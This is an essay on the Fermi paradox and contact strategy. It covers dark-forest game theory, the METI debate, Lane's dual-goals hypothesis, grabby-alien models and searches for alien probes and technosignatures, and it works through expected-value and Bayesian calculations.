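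A selfish watcher might make contact to influence a young civilization while it is still weak. In the earlier example, a planet had a 10% chance of producing a rival that would do 100 units of harm, for an expected loss of 10. If friendly contact halved that chance, the expected loss would fall to 5. But if the inhabitants learned enough from it to do twice as much harm, the expected loss would return to 10.

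### How motives lead to outcomes

*Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) examines many ways contact might go. It distinguishes a selfish extraterrestrial intelligence, which values only its own lives or welfare, from a universalist one, which values lives or welfare wherever they occur. The table arranges some of the paper's scenarios by motive.

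| What the ETI values | How it might benefit or spare us | How it might harm us |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, with no need to grow | It has no use for our resources and may share its science | It spreads its beliefs by force, or keeps us for entertainment |
| Itself, while growing as fast as it can | It brings us into its economy on good terms | It consumes our resources and destroys us if we get in the way |
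| Lives or happiness anywhere | It helps us with hunger, disease or a looming catastrophe | It uses our resources to support more lives, or happier ones, without us |
| Civilizations anywhere | It protects us | It destroys us because it thinks we threaten the others |

A universalist extraterrestrial intelligence could be as dangerous as a selfish one. Baum and colleagues think that if it decided to destroy us for the sake of others, it would probably do so early in our expansion, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. Even a well-meaning visitor might bring a disease or an invasive species.

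They don't estimate how likely any of this is, and they warn that a long list of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely. They also give some reasons for hope. Aggressive civilizations may tend to destroy themselves, and those that grow too fast may exhaust their resources and collapse, so the surviving old ones may be restrained. This argument seems to support restraint in using resources better than restraint toward strangers, since a civilization could conserve its own resources for a billion years and still attack anyone who came near.

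The watcher has the same problem in reverse. It doesn't know what the inhabitants will value by the time they are powerful.

### The dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, every civilization is like an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest, who shoots any other hunter he finds. Lane identifies three premises behind this idea: civilizations can't establish trust across interstellar distances; a harmless civilization can quickly become dangerous, as human technology did in about 300 years; and whoever attacks first may win outright.

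Suppose two civilizations discover each other at the same moment. If both hold fire, each gets 10 points. If only one strikes, the victim gets 0 and the attacker gets 9, because attacking takes some effort. If both strike, each has some chance of surviving and gets 4 on average. Let *q* be the chance that the other side strikes. Holding fire is then worth 10(1 − *q*), and striking is worth 9(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Holding fire is better only if *q* is below 20%.

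Both sides do best if neither strikes, but attacking becomes rational for a side that sees just over a 20% chance that the other will strike. Each side can work out that the other reasons the same way, which makes its suspicion more reasonable. Political theorists call this a Hobbesian trap.

The two sides in the Cold War could at least talk and inspect each other's weapons. At 100 light-years, a message and its reply would take at least 200 years, and a hostile civilization could promise peace as easily as a friendly one. Even an honest promise may be out of date when it arrives, because the senders may have changed their minds or built something new. People often learn to cooperate through tit-for-tat, in which each side copies the other's last move. Lane argues that this fails when neither side can tell what the other's moves mean, and that repeated messages would also give away the sender's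 location.

*The Dark Forest* combines hiding with attacking, but a civilization could do one without the other. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) distinguishes hiding from the Berserker strategy, in which a civilization sends out probes to destroy possible rivals before they become a threat. The paper considers civilizations that travel at nearly the speed of light. Time passes slowly for them, so a dangerous newcomer could seem to appear suddenly, which would give them a strong motive for either strategy. Lane expects the Berserker strategy to appeal most to a civilization that thinks it is among the first in its region. Later civilizations have more reason to hide, because an attack might reveal them to an older one.

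### How sure does the watcher have to be?

Suppose the watcher is considering only whether to send a greeting. A friendly reply would gain it 1 unit, and a hostile reply would lose it 1,000. If *p* is the probability that the reply is friendly, contact pays only if

*p* > 1,000(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* has to be above 99.9%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a stranger 100 light-years away.

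The result depends heavily on the figure of 1,000, which I assumed for illustration. That figure depends on what the watcher wants. A civilization that expects to live for billions of years might put the loss from being destroyed at millions of units. A machine built to converse with aliens, which has never met any, might lose very little by being destroyed. If it would lose no more than it could gain, it should make contact whenever it thought a friendly reply more likely than a hostile one.

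The watcher should also count only the risk that contact adds. If hostile neighbours would have found it anyway in 99 cases out of 100, calling them adds an expected loss of only 10, and the required confidence falls to about 91%. Friendly neighbours might have found it too, so the gain from calling could also be smaller. The watcher could cut the added risk by a similar amount by talking through a probe that gives no clue to where it came from, which is much safer than running a beacon at home.

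### What a first strike risks

A civilization can switch off its transmitters, but the oxygen in its planet's air may still show that the planet has life. Lane thinks an advanced civilization could cloak its planet, but astronomers elsewhere may have catalogued the planet millions of years before the civilization learned how. Hiding its technology could still be useful, because its planet would then look like any other planet with life. That would not protect it from a hunter that attacks every planet with life it finds.

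Attacking an inhabited planet is also risky. If the planet is 100 light years away, the attacker sees it as it was 100 years ago, and a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed would take another 1,000 years to arrive. By then the planet's inhabitants may have settled elsewhere, and any survivors will know that they have an enemy. Suppose the planet has a 10% chance of becoming a dangerous rival if left alone, and a failed attack makes it one for certain. Attacking is then better than doing nothing only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

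The less likely the planet is to become dangerous, the more reliable the weapon has to be. With a 1% chance of a rival, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1, while an attack that fails 2% of the time has an expected loss of 2. Lane quotes the US vice president Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda to get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain. That is a bad rule here because it would favor attacking.

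When one civilisation finds another, others may also be watching. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) considers an agent that has located a neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither, without knowing who else is there. Ten of the sixteen earlier treatments that Dam examined assume a known set of players. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), whose paper Dam discusses, apply a two-player model of the Cold War to first contact and warn that a lack of communication could lead both sides into a Hobbesian trap.

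In one of Dam's examples, the neighbour is certain to attack on every turn after the first, and each attack succeeds 99% of the time. The agent's own strikes succeed 90% of the time. Over three turns, an agent that strikes will be alive at the start of 2.63 of them on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking is therefore the better choice if nobody else is involved, and it remains so, whatever else the agent believes, as long as the agent puts the chance of an unseen third party acting at 44.5% or less. Above that, the better choice depends on what the third party might do. For example, the third party might destroy the neighbour itself and then attack anyone who had struck first. If the agent looks 200 turns beyond the first, the limit falls to 3.9%.

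This shows that the dark forest argument needs an assumption about third parties. A powerful witness that valued the victim's survival, for example, would have reason to turn on the attacker. The result doesn't favor peace either, because with nothing assumed about the unseen agents, the limit is below 50% for every choice, including collaboration. Dam also reports a more hopeful argument by Jebari and Asker (2024) that finding one civilization nearby suggests there are many more, and that something has kept them from attacking one another. If both sides reasoned this way, they would avoid the trap.

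### Should humans transmit?

Humans face the same decision in the debate over METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence), with far less information than an advanced watcher would have. According to *The Search for Technosignatures*, Douglas Vakoch argues that we should transmit because others may be waiting for us to make the first move. If so, a reply would also show that somebody had been deliberately keeping quiet. Brin reports that Alexander Zaitsev, who has sent messages with powerful planetary radars, regards nearby civilizations that stay silent as cowards who need coaxing.

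Brin replies that if everyone else is quiet, they may know something we don't. He wants a broad international discussion before anyone transmits. He helped draft two protocols in the early 1990s, one on what to do after detecting a signal and the other on sending messages unprompted. The first, now a widely accepted guideline, includes a rule that astronomers should not answer a signal before international consultation. Brin and others later resigned from SETI committees over what they saw as reckless transmissions. The astronomer Seth Shostak objects that consultation could only end in a permanent ban, because no level of risk is acceptable when the possible outcome is lethal. Brin answers that geneticists once paused their work to agree on safety rules, and that the rules hardly slowed them down.

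Hanson thinks the case for waiting is strong at any distance. Contact can bring us useful information, but a single enemy can destroy us. If aliens are close enough to answer within centuries, there must be thousands of civilizations, and their silence is worrying. If they are far away, we will probably be extinct or have learned most of what they know before they answer, but they might still see us as a competitor.

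He also objects to letting each group decide for itself, because the most optimistic group then decides for everyone. If 20 groups can transmit, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that transmitting is safe, there is an 88% chance that at least one will transmit.

Supporters of METI often reply that we are already visible. Baum and colleagues note that radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century. Hanson agrees that accidental signals matter, and says that by one measure they have reached about a million times as many possible listeners as deliberate ones, but he treats this as a reason to worry about the accidental signals too. At the time, the Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico cost about $10 million a year and transmitted for about 2% of its operating time, so the transmissions cost about two billionths of world income. Assuming they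 were worth roughly that much, Hanson estimates that continuing them would be a bad deal if in the long run they raised the chance of aliens destroying us by even one in a billion.

That is a very strict standard, and nobody can show whether either radar or METI meets it. Hanson also acknowledges that his calculation leaves out any benefit from friendly aliens. It assumes, too, that aliens wouldn't have found us without the radar.

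The content of a message may also matter. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow, who also replied to Brin, imagines a species that became intelligent while fighting a rival intelligent species. Such a species might be automatically hostile to any other, and its version of SETI could be a search for enemies. He suggests not describing our appearance, so that we could pretend to belong to the listeners' own species. Baum and colleagues advise against sending details of our biology, which an enemy could use to design a weapon.

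*A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) proposes a safer way to test whether anyone nearby is waiting for an invitation to make contact. It describes a website that asks extraterrestrials who are already observing us to get in touch, for example by e-mail. The website adds almost no risk, because anyone who can read it from nearby already knows that we are here.

### Lane's dual-goals hypothesis

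Lane tries to predict what an extraterrestrial intelligence would do without knowing its final goals. He assumes it has two instrumental goals, surviving and acquiring resources. He argues that an old civilization can get its materials and energy around its own star, so the resource it would want from elsewhere is information. Survival gives it a reason to find and remove threats. Other civilizations are the worst threats and the richest sources of information, so both goals lead it to search for them.

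Lane imagines a civilization with two factions. The Defenders care mainly about survival, and the Explorers also want to satisfy their curiosity. The Defenders would veto any beacon, but both factions would agree to observe other worlds secretly, first with telescopes and then with probes.

Secrecy protects both kinds of information that Lane's civilization wants. Military information is most useful when the other side doesn't know you have it. In rock, paper, scissors, for instance, knowing your opponent's next move is useless if they find out and change it. If a planet's inhabitants learned about the watcher, they might demand something in return, copy its technology, prepare a defence or tell a stronger civilization where the watcher lives. Like Smart, Lane thinks contact could make the inhabitants' culture less distinctive and so less informative.

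Lane also expects little colonization, beyond what the civilization needs to survive a disaster such as the death of its star. The home planet would gain little from distant colonies, and anyone who found one could probably find the rest. The colonies would also diverge and might come to fear one another, creating a dark forest within the civilization. This last objection also applies to Lane's own plan to spread intelligent probes with the power to destroy civilizations across the Galaxy, since the probes could diverge too.

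The watcher would keep collecting information until the danger from the inhabitants outweighed the information's value, and then it would end the threat. Suppose the planet supplies 1 unit of information a year, and the watcher would lose 1,000 units if the inhabitants became too powerful to stop. It should keep watching while the chance of that in the coming year is below 0.1%, and end the threat once the chance is higher. A pure Berserker would have no reason to wait. Lane's account is that we still exist because the watcher finds us interesting and we are not yet dangerous.

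Lane uses "termination" to mean whatever removes the threat, whether or not that is extinction. His two goals seem to favour the mildest measure that works. A watcher that secretly sabotaged the inhabitants' most dangerous research would remain safe and still have a planet to study. Extinction makes sense only if gentler measures are too unreliable, or if the watcher has little left to learn from the planet. If the watcher learns most from advanced civilizations, as Vinding suggests, the inhabitants would be most informative just when they were becoming dangerous.

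The weakest part of the hypothesis is its treatment of final goals. Lane sets them aside because we can't know them, and thinks they are unlikely to affect us unless they involve less advanced civilizations. But many possible final goals involve such civilizations, including compassion, religious duty and a love of living things. A civilization with those goals could share both of Lane's objectives and still refuse to destroy anyone.

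### Zoos, quiet expansion and relatives

In 1973, John Ball proposed a gentler reason for secrecy with his zoo hypothesis, in which others keep Earth as a wilderness preserve. Martyn Fogg later added, in his interdict hypothesis, that an undisturbed planet produces more valuable information. In some versions, a "Galactic Club" of civilizations has agreed to leave us alone until we are ready. Baum and colleagues suggest these civilizations might be waiting for milestones such as faster travel, a long-term METI programme, sustainable development and international unity.

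Whether a zoo is safe for its inhabitants depends on why it exists. Baum and colleagues distinguish people who protect an ecosystem for their own benefit from those who protect it for its own sake. A keeper who wants our information might behave like Lane's civilization once we became dangerous. A keeper who values us for our own sake would look for another way to limit the danger, perhaps by keeping us in our own planetary system.

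Vinding describes a civilization that expands much farther than Lane's would. In what he calls quiet expansion, it spreads across many star systems without visibly changing them, lets life develop there, and stops new civilizations before they can rival it. Staying thinly spread might reduce conflict within the civilization, and staying quiet might help it to study others or to avoid provoking a coalition of stronger neighbours. Vinding thinks people dismiss this form of expansion too easily, though he doesn't claim that it is the most likely one.

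A civilization that stays hidden can expand as fast as its more visible rivals if both can travel close to the maximum possible speed. One objection is that avoiding large, visible projects leaves it with less energy for expansion, but building those projects also takes resources away from expansion, and small probes don't need a whole star's power.

Hanson proposes a mixture of hiding and contact in his essay *UFOs*. He doesn't claim that his story is true, only that it isn't crazy to think aliens are behind UFO reports. He supposes that life began on a planet he calls Eden, through an event so rare that it happens only once in a million galaxies. A rock from Eden later carried life into the crowded cluster where the Sun and thousands of other stars were forming. Life spread among their planets, the stars drifted apart, and a civilization arose on one of those planets millions of years before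 ours.

In Hanson's scenario, the siblings enforce a rule against expanding aggressively or making big, visible changes to the universe. They could destroy us to make sure we never break it, but they value something about us and would prefer us to follow it willingly. So they use our respect for status, staying nearby for a long time and occasionally letting us see something very impressive, without threatening us. He thinks we might come to see them as the highest-ranking members of our own tribe, guess their rule and adopt it.

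He thinks the siblings would avoid conversation because we would ask about their history and plans, and would hate some of the answers. We would also learn something if they refused to answer a question. Their distant government might worry that representatives who talked with us would start to side with us. By this report's definition, the siblings do make contact even without talking, since they deliberately reveal themselves.

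The plan seems unlikely to work. Glimpses brief enough to protect the siblings' secrets may also be too brief to convince most people that anybody is there, and people won't imitate someone they don't believe exists. Even those who are convinced would have to guess the rule. A civilization that wanted us to follow the rule could state it in one anonymous message and refuse to answer questions. We might resent that, but we would know the rule.

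### What if one of them breaks the silence?

A rule of silence seems to work only if every civilization follows it. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* notes that a single dissenting civilization could make contact and end our isolation. If 100 civilizations know about us, and each independently has a 95% chance of staying quiet, the chance that they all do is 0.6%. Factions within a civilization make silence even less likely. Humans, for example, haven't agreed on a policy for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI).

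One reply is that a single civilization controls the whole region, so only it has to keep quiet. Lane thinks only one advanced civilization would be active in a region at a time. In Hanson's scenario, our alien siblings control Earth's surroundings because they developed first and the next unrelated aliens are many galaxies away. An early civilization that expanded quietly could similarly impose its policy on a huge volume of space.

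This assumes that the first civilization had a long enough lead, and that it has stayed united for millions of years even though orders take a long time to travel across its territory. Lane adds that any civilization that replaced it would have the same motives, but that follows only if his hypothesis is already true. The region must also be very large, because a civilization that controlled everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth could stop ships from farther away but couldn't easily stop us from receiving radio signals from beyond its borders.

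A quiet majority might also police the rest. This could work against settlers, because enforcers could catch slow ships and settlements take time to grow. Radio is much harder to police because nothing can overtake a message once it is sent. The enforcers would have to watch every possible transmitter or block signals near Earth. Baum and colleagues mention an extreme version of such blocking, a virtual planetarium built around our planet to make the universe look empty. The enforcers would also have to police without our noticing.

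Perhaps every civilization has its own reason to be quiet, so that no agreement or police force is needed. Beatriz Gato-Rivera's Undetectability Conjecture is that all advanced civilizations choose to be inconspicuous. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that natural selection could have the same effect without anyone choosing it. If conspicuous civilizations tend to die, most of the survivors will be quiet, some of them by accident. Lane points out that a single hunter is enough to put every other civilization in its range in a dark forest, whether they know it or not.

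A civilization's signals keep spreading after it is gone, but they take only as long to pass a given planet as the civilization spent broadcasting. If a hunter destroyed each civilization after 100 years of broadcasting, and signals from one such civilization reached Earth every 10,000 years, there would be something for us to hear only 1% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how brief broadcasts could be common in the Galaxy's history and still be easy to miss.

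This explanation requires nearly every civilization either to value its own survival and recognize the danger, or to die soon after it becomes conspicuous. An agent whose final goal is to spread its beliefs or be remembered might satisfy neither condition. It could rationally broadcast even if it expected to die for it. It could also put its transmitters in thousands of empty systems, and the hunters would have to find and destroy them all.

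## What the absence of visible visitors shows

There is no accepted evidence of other civilizations, but how much we can infer from that depends on what they would be doing. Some policies would be hard to miss from Earth, while others would leave us nothing to find.

| Policy | What we would expect to see | How much silence counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, visible expansion | Large altered regions of the sky, or no free Earth at all | Strongly |
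| A beacon aimed at us | A strong signal from a nearby star | Strongly, at the wavelengths we have searched |
| A probe that makes no effort to hide | An object in orbit, on the Moon or among the asteroids | Moderately, since few people have looked |
| A hidden probe | Nothing, or an occasional glimpse | Weakly |
| Watching from home | Nothing | Hardly at all |

Suppose that before we look, three possibilities seem equally likely: nobody is nearby, somebody nearby runs a beacon, or somebody has hidden a probe here. Our search would detect a beacon 90% of the time and a probe 5% of the time, and it finds nothing. The chance that nobody is nearby rises from 33% to 49%, the chance of a beacon falls to 5%, and the chance of a hidden probe rises to 46%. The probe's chance rises only because a beacon is now much less likely, and the probe is now slightly less likely than nobody being nearby.

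More searching of the same kind would do little to separate the two remaining explanations. Anyone who believes in the probe can explain each failed search by supposing that the probe is better hidden, and no failed search can count against a perfectly hidden one. Such a probe could still exist, but its probability then depends almost entirely on what we believed before looking.

Our searches have also been limited. *Solar Hegemony* (2025) repeats an estimate that our searches for technology so far amount to sampling a large bathtub of water from the Earth's oceans. Many explanations are also consistent with silence alone. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) describes possible scenarios using eight quantities, and counts a combination of values as a solution if it makes the probability of contact 5% or less. The solutions tend to have short-lived spacefaring civilizations, but otherwise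 they spread across the whole range without distinct clusters.

### Grabby aliens

The most visible policy is the easiest to study. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) model "grabby" civilizations, which spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they control, and keep it unless another grabby civilization takes it. The model can apply even if most civilizations don't behave this way. Its three parameters are a power, a timescale and a speed.

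The power comes from the number of "hard steps" in evolution. A hard step is a change that would take much longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable, so life on most planets never makes it. If a civilization requires *n* hard steps, the chance that all of them have happened by time *t* is proportional to

*t*ⁿ

With six hard steps, doubling the available time makes success 64 times as likely. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics, because a human cancer typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell.

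On the few planets where life succeeds, each hard step and the habitable time left at the end all last about the same time on average, however difficult the steps were. Earth's habitable window is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 5.4/0.4 − 1 = 12.5 hard steps. The 1.1 billion years that remain for complex life suggest 3.9 by the same calculation. Hanson and colleagues use six as their middle estimate for the power and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

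The timescale determines how common grabby civilizations are. Hanson and colleagues assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, which makes today's date roughly a random draw from the dates at which such civilizations begin. This doesn't require believing that humanity will become grabby. They compare it to estimating a planet's gravity from how high you think you could jump there, which works even if you never jump.

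Hanson and colleagues conclude from our empty sky that grabby civilizations spread at more than half the speed of light. They estimate that these civilizations control a third to a half of the universe at the average date when a new one begins, and that any region we could see would typically look much larger than the full Moon. We see none, and a high speed would explain why. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, a civilization that started a billion light-years away and spread at a third of light speed would be visible to us for two billion years before it arrived. At 90% of light speed, it would be visible for only 111 million years. When civilizations spread fast, observers they haven't yet reached will probably see none of them.

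"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" uses three parameters to estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. If these estimates are right, the absence of visible aliens is compatible with their already being widespread.

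Their result for quiet civilizations is much less encouraging. If grabby civilizations grow out of quiet ones that last a million years, then expecting even one other quiet civilization ever to have existed in our Galaxy requires more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. Expecting one to be active in the Galaxy now requires more than ten million. The watcher 100 light-years away would require a far higher ratio. On Zuckerman's figures, about 700 of the Galaxy's 20 billion old, single, Sun-like stars are that close, so expecting one active civilization among them would take roughly 300 trillion quiet civilizations per grabby one.

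These ratios assume that quiet civilizations stay small. The model leaves out civilizations that spread quietly, which could have a station 100 light-years from Earth even if they began far away. It also rejects the zoo hypothesis by assuming that anyone born inside grabby territory would notice. Ivliev accepts that the empty sky suggests loud, galaxy-spanning civilizations are rare or absent, but not that quiet machines are. A reader's comment on Hanson's blog post *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* suggests that there may be no loud civilizations because one early, quiet civilization stops them over a huge volume of space.

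Hanson and colleagues consider the possibility that grabby civilizations change their space too subtly for us to have noticed. In that case, we could no longer infer their speed from our empty sky, and they might be slower. Astronomers could test this by looking for long circular arcs in the sky, where an altered region meets an unaltered one, although they would have to guess what kind of difference to look for.

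### Is humanity early?

Hanson and colleagues think their model explains why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. If life needs six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. Nearly all civilizations should then appear in the far future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

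Grabby civilizations, which expand and take over the space they reach, would explain why humans evolved so early in the universe's history. Once they have filled the universe, no one else can evolve under an empty sky, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have evolved before then.

But small stars may be bad places for life. *Solar Hegemony* argues that red dwarfs, the smallest and most common stars, are unlikely to host observers like us. That would explain why we appeared so soon and why we orbit a yellow star. Zuckerman also excludes most red dwarfs from his survey, and notes that two planets of the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 seem to have lost their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that the usual objections to red dwarfs assume a path to intelligence much like Earth's. For example, many planets are probably covered by oceans, and most of those objections would hardly matter on them.

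Excluding long-lived planets doesn't entirely remove the puzzle. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years and there are six hard steps, we are still among the first 10.6% of civilizations. But an event with a one in ten chance needs much less explaining than one with a chance of less than one in a hundred.

A more basic objection is that there may be no hard steps at all. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking them improbable. Mills and colleagues argue that something can happen once for other reasons. The Earth may also have been unfit for complex cells, and later for animals, until its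 surface environment had changed. We would then have appeared late in Earth's habitable life because slow geological processes delayed us, not because we were lucky. (Vinding makes a similar point about competition. The first organisms to fill a niche may prevent any others from evolving into it.)

Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. If they are right, the argument that we are early loses its basis. Civilizations would also probably be more common than Hanson and colleagues think, which would make the silence harder to explain.

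The dispute also concerns how to reason from our own existence. *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* is Hanson's reply to Tristan Cook, who extended the model and examined how its results depend on the rule used for such reasoning. One common rule treats us as a random sample from all observers of some kind. Cook reports that under this rule he could not reproduce the finding that there are grabby civilizations in our future.

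The model shows that a universe with many loud civilizations could look empty to us. The evidence that we live in such a universe is much weaker, because it depends on red dwarfs being habitable, on hard steps that may not exist and on a disputed rule of inference. If any of these assumptions is wrong, loud civilizations could be very rare.

### Looking for energy use

A civilization that uses a large share of its star's light has to get rid of the heat. Machines that absorb sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun reach roughly room temperature and glow most brightly in the infrared, at wavelengths of about 10 micrometres. Astronomers can therefore look for stars and galaxies that are too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared. Warm dust produces a similar glow, so a star or galaxy like this is only a candidate.

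Surveys of this kind have produced no accepted evidence of alien engineering. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, describes them as initial searches and wants much more sensitive ones. He also cites work suggesting that large structures around stars may not last long after their builders stop maintaining them. If so, the surveys would mostly reveal civilizations that were still active when the light we detect left them.

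A spacefaring civilization could easily escape notice. One that used a million times as much power as humanity would have ample power to launch probes, yet it would need only about one twenty-millionth of the power output of a star like the Sun. These surveys can therefore provide strong evidence against civilizations that use most of their star's energy, but they provide almost no evidence for or against a watcher with modest energy needs.

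### Looking for objects near Earth

Searches of the solar system cover a much longer period than radio searches. A radio search detects a civilization only if its signal is passing Earth now, while a probe on the Moon could have arrived a billion years ago. Crawford gives a very optimistic example in which one new civilization appears in the Galaxy every year and lasts 1,000 years. Only about 1,000 would exist today, and the nearest would probably be thousands of light-years away. But about ten billion would have existed over the Galaxy's history, and around one star in ten would have hosted one. Some of those civilizations might have left something here.

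Few people have looked for alien probes. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025) note in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* that astronomers searched near Earth with optical telescopes in the early 1980s and found none. Astronomers today have to distinguish any alien object from thousands of satellites and millions of reflective pieces of debris.

Villarroel and colleagues describe several ways to look for alien objects near Earth without confusing them with human satellites. Astronomers could use space telescopes to search beyond the orbits of most satellites. They could also study the reddest uncatalogued objects in Earth orbit, because long exposure to space darkens and reddens metal. A third option is to search inside the Earth's shadow, which has a radius of 8 or 9 degrees in the sky at an altitude of about 36,000 kilometres, where many communications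 satellites orbit. Objects in the shadow can't reflect direct sunlight, so one that shines there probably makes its own light.

A search of 30-second exposures from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California, found events near the centre of Earth's shadow that weren't in any catalogue. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and say that identifying an object would require measuring its distance and spectrum. The method can't find a dead or dark probe, so a probe built to hide could easily avoid detection.

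### Flashes on old photographs

Astronomers can also avoid confusion with human satellites by studying photographs taken before October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Villarroel and her collaborators have searched photographic plates from a sky survey at Palomar Observatory for transients, points of light that appear on one exposure and are missing from others. In the most striking case, three bright "stars" appeared and vanished within 50 minutes on 19 July 1952. A flat, shiny object tumbling in a high orbit could produce brief, starlike flashes, but a flaw in a plate could also look like a star.

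In 2025, two papers reported patterns that plate flaws shouldn't produce. Bruehl and Villarroel found more transients around the dates of nuclear tests, and Villarroel and colleagues found unusually few in the Earth's shadow, where objects that shine by reflected sunlight would disappear but plate flaws would be just as common.

In March 2026, Doherty, an independent researcher, reported in *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* that he had reproduced both patterns. He found 499 transients in Earth's shadow, or 0.46% of the total, compared with the roughly 1.4% he expected.

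That implies a catalogue of about 108,000 transients. If the shortfall is real and sunlit objects caused it, roughly two-thirds of the transients, or more than 70,000, would be reflections. That is so many flashes from objects nobody launched that an error in the expected 1.4% seems more likely, since the right figure depends on where the telescope was pointing and when. A replication can show that a pattern is in the data, but not what caused it.

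*The Search for Technosignatures* reports several critiques. In 2024, Hambly and Blair argued that transients from the earlier searches could be flaws in the photographic emulsion. In 2026, one critique disputed the shortfall in the shadow, and another attributed the link with nuclear tests entirely to the telescope's observing schedule. The schedule is a serious problem because if the telescope took more plates around the dates of tests, it would record more transients then, even if every transient was a flaw.

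*Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (2026) tries to distinguish real light from plate flaws case by case. Telescopes often distort stars away from the centre of the view into small comet shapes, an effect called coma. Light from a real flash should be distorted in the same way as the stars around it, but a flaw in the plate need not be. This is a better test than counting transients because it examines the image itself. The paper notes that several of its transients occurred within days or weeks of nuclear tests. But two date from 1950, when there were no tests anywhere, and its only transient from 1949 came about four months before that year's single test.

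Even if a flash were proven real, it might have come from some unknown natural process in or above the atmosphere rather than from a probe. For now, the evidence justifies examining the original plates and looking for new flashes with modern instruments, but it doesn't noticeably raise the chance that somebody has visited.

### What the lack of known probes implies

Zuckerman draws a much stronger conclusion from the lack of evidence for alien probes. The Sun and its neighbours move relative to one another at about 48 kilometres a second, so the stars near us keep changing. Over 2 billion years, the region within 100 light-years of the Sun has swept out a tube about 320,000 light-years long. Zuckerman calculates that about 2 million old, single, Sun-like stars have come that close to the Sun in that time.

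Earth's oxygen was detectable throughout that time, so Zuckerman thinks a curious civilization that wanted company would have sent a probe, probably into a high Earth orbit where it could remain for a very long time. Because we know of no such probe, he infers that none of those 2 million stars had such a civilization when they passed.

He extends this to the whole Galaxy, which has about 20 billion similar stars. If 10,000 of these hosted such civilizations at any one time, about one civilization should have passed us and sent a probe. He therefore suggests an upper limit of around 10,000 civilizations. But when the expected number is one, there is still a 37% chance that none sent a probe. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an expected number of three, which raises the limit to about 30,000.

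The limit rises further if some civilizations didn't send probes or if we would have missed them. If only one in ten sent a probe, and we would have noticed only one in ten of those, the limit becomes 3 million. The share we would have noticed may be even lower, because few people have searched and human debris now makes searching difficult in the high orbits that Zuckerman considers most likely. A probe might also have broken up or drifted away after a billion years.

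Zuckerman's argument gives good reason to doubt that many communicative civilizations have passed close by, provided their probes were meant to be found and built to last. It provides almost no evidence about Hippke's spies or Lane's lurkers, and none about civilizations that stay at home.

### How much should silence change our minds?

Vinding estimates the probability that advanced aliens are on or around Earth now. He starts with a 10% chance that some civilization could have reached us by now, and a 10% chance that such a civilization would be here. Multiplying these gives a prior of 1%, which is the probability before considering any evidence from around Earth. He calls all his figures rough and says a prior a few orders of magnitude lower could be defensible.

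If aliens were here, he gives a 10% chance that we would see no trace of them, about 30% that we would have occasional sightings, and about 60% that nobody could miss them. If nobody is here, he gives a 98% chance of no truly unusual sightings and about 1.5% of occasional ones, caused by something like secret human aircraft.

If we have seen nothing truly unusual, the probability that they are here is

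(0.01 × 0.10)/(0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.1%

If people have occasionally seen something truly unusual, it is

(0.01 × 0.30)/(0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.015) = 17%

Finding no trace divides the odds by about ten, and the unusual sightings multiply them by twenty. Together they about double the odds, so the answer depends heavily on the prior odds.

| Prior | After no trace | After occasional, truly unusual sightings |
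|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.2% |

The prior is very hard to settle. The empty sky is a reason to set it low, but Vinding thinks people set it too low. Suppose each region 300 million light-years in radius has one advanced civilization. The one in our region could have reached us by now. Most of the others would be so far away that the light now reaching us from their regions left before they existed. So even if a third of such civilizations made large visible changes, we might not have seen any of those changes yet.

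The 1.5% figure matters even more if we want to use the sightings as evidence. It is the chance of *truly* unusual sightings without aliens, but we only have unexplained reports, which can arise when people misjudge distances or sensors fail. If we put the chance of such reports without aliens at 50%, the same calculation with a 1% prior gives 0.6% instead of 17%. The sightings would then slightly lower the probability, because Vinding expects that aliens would probably be unmistakable.

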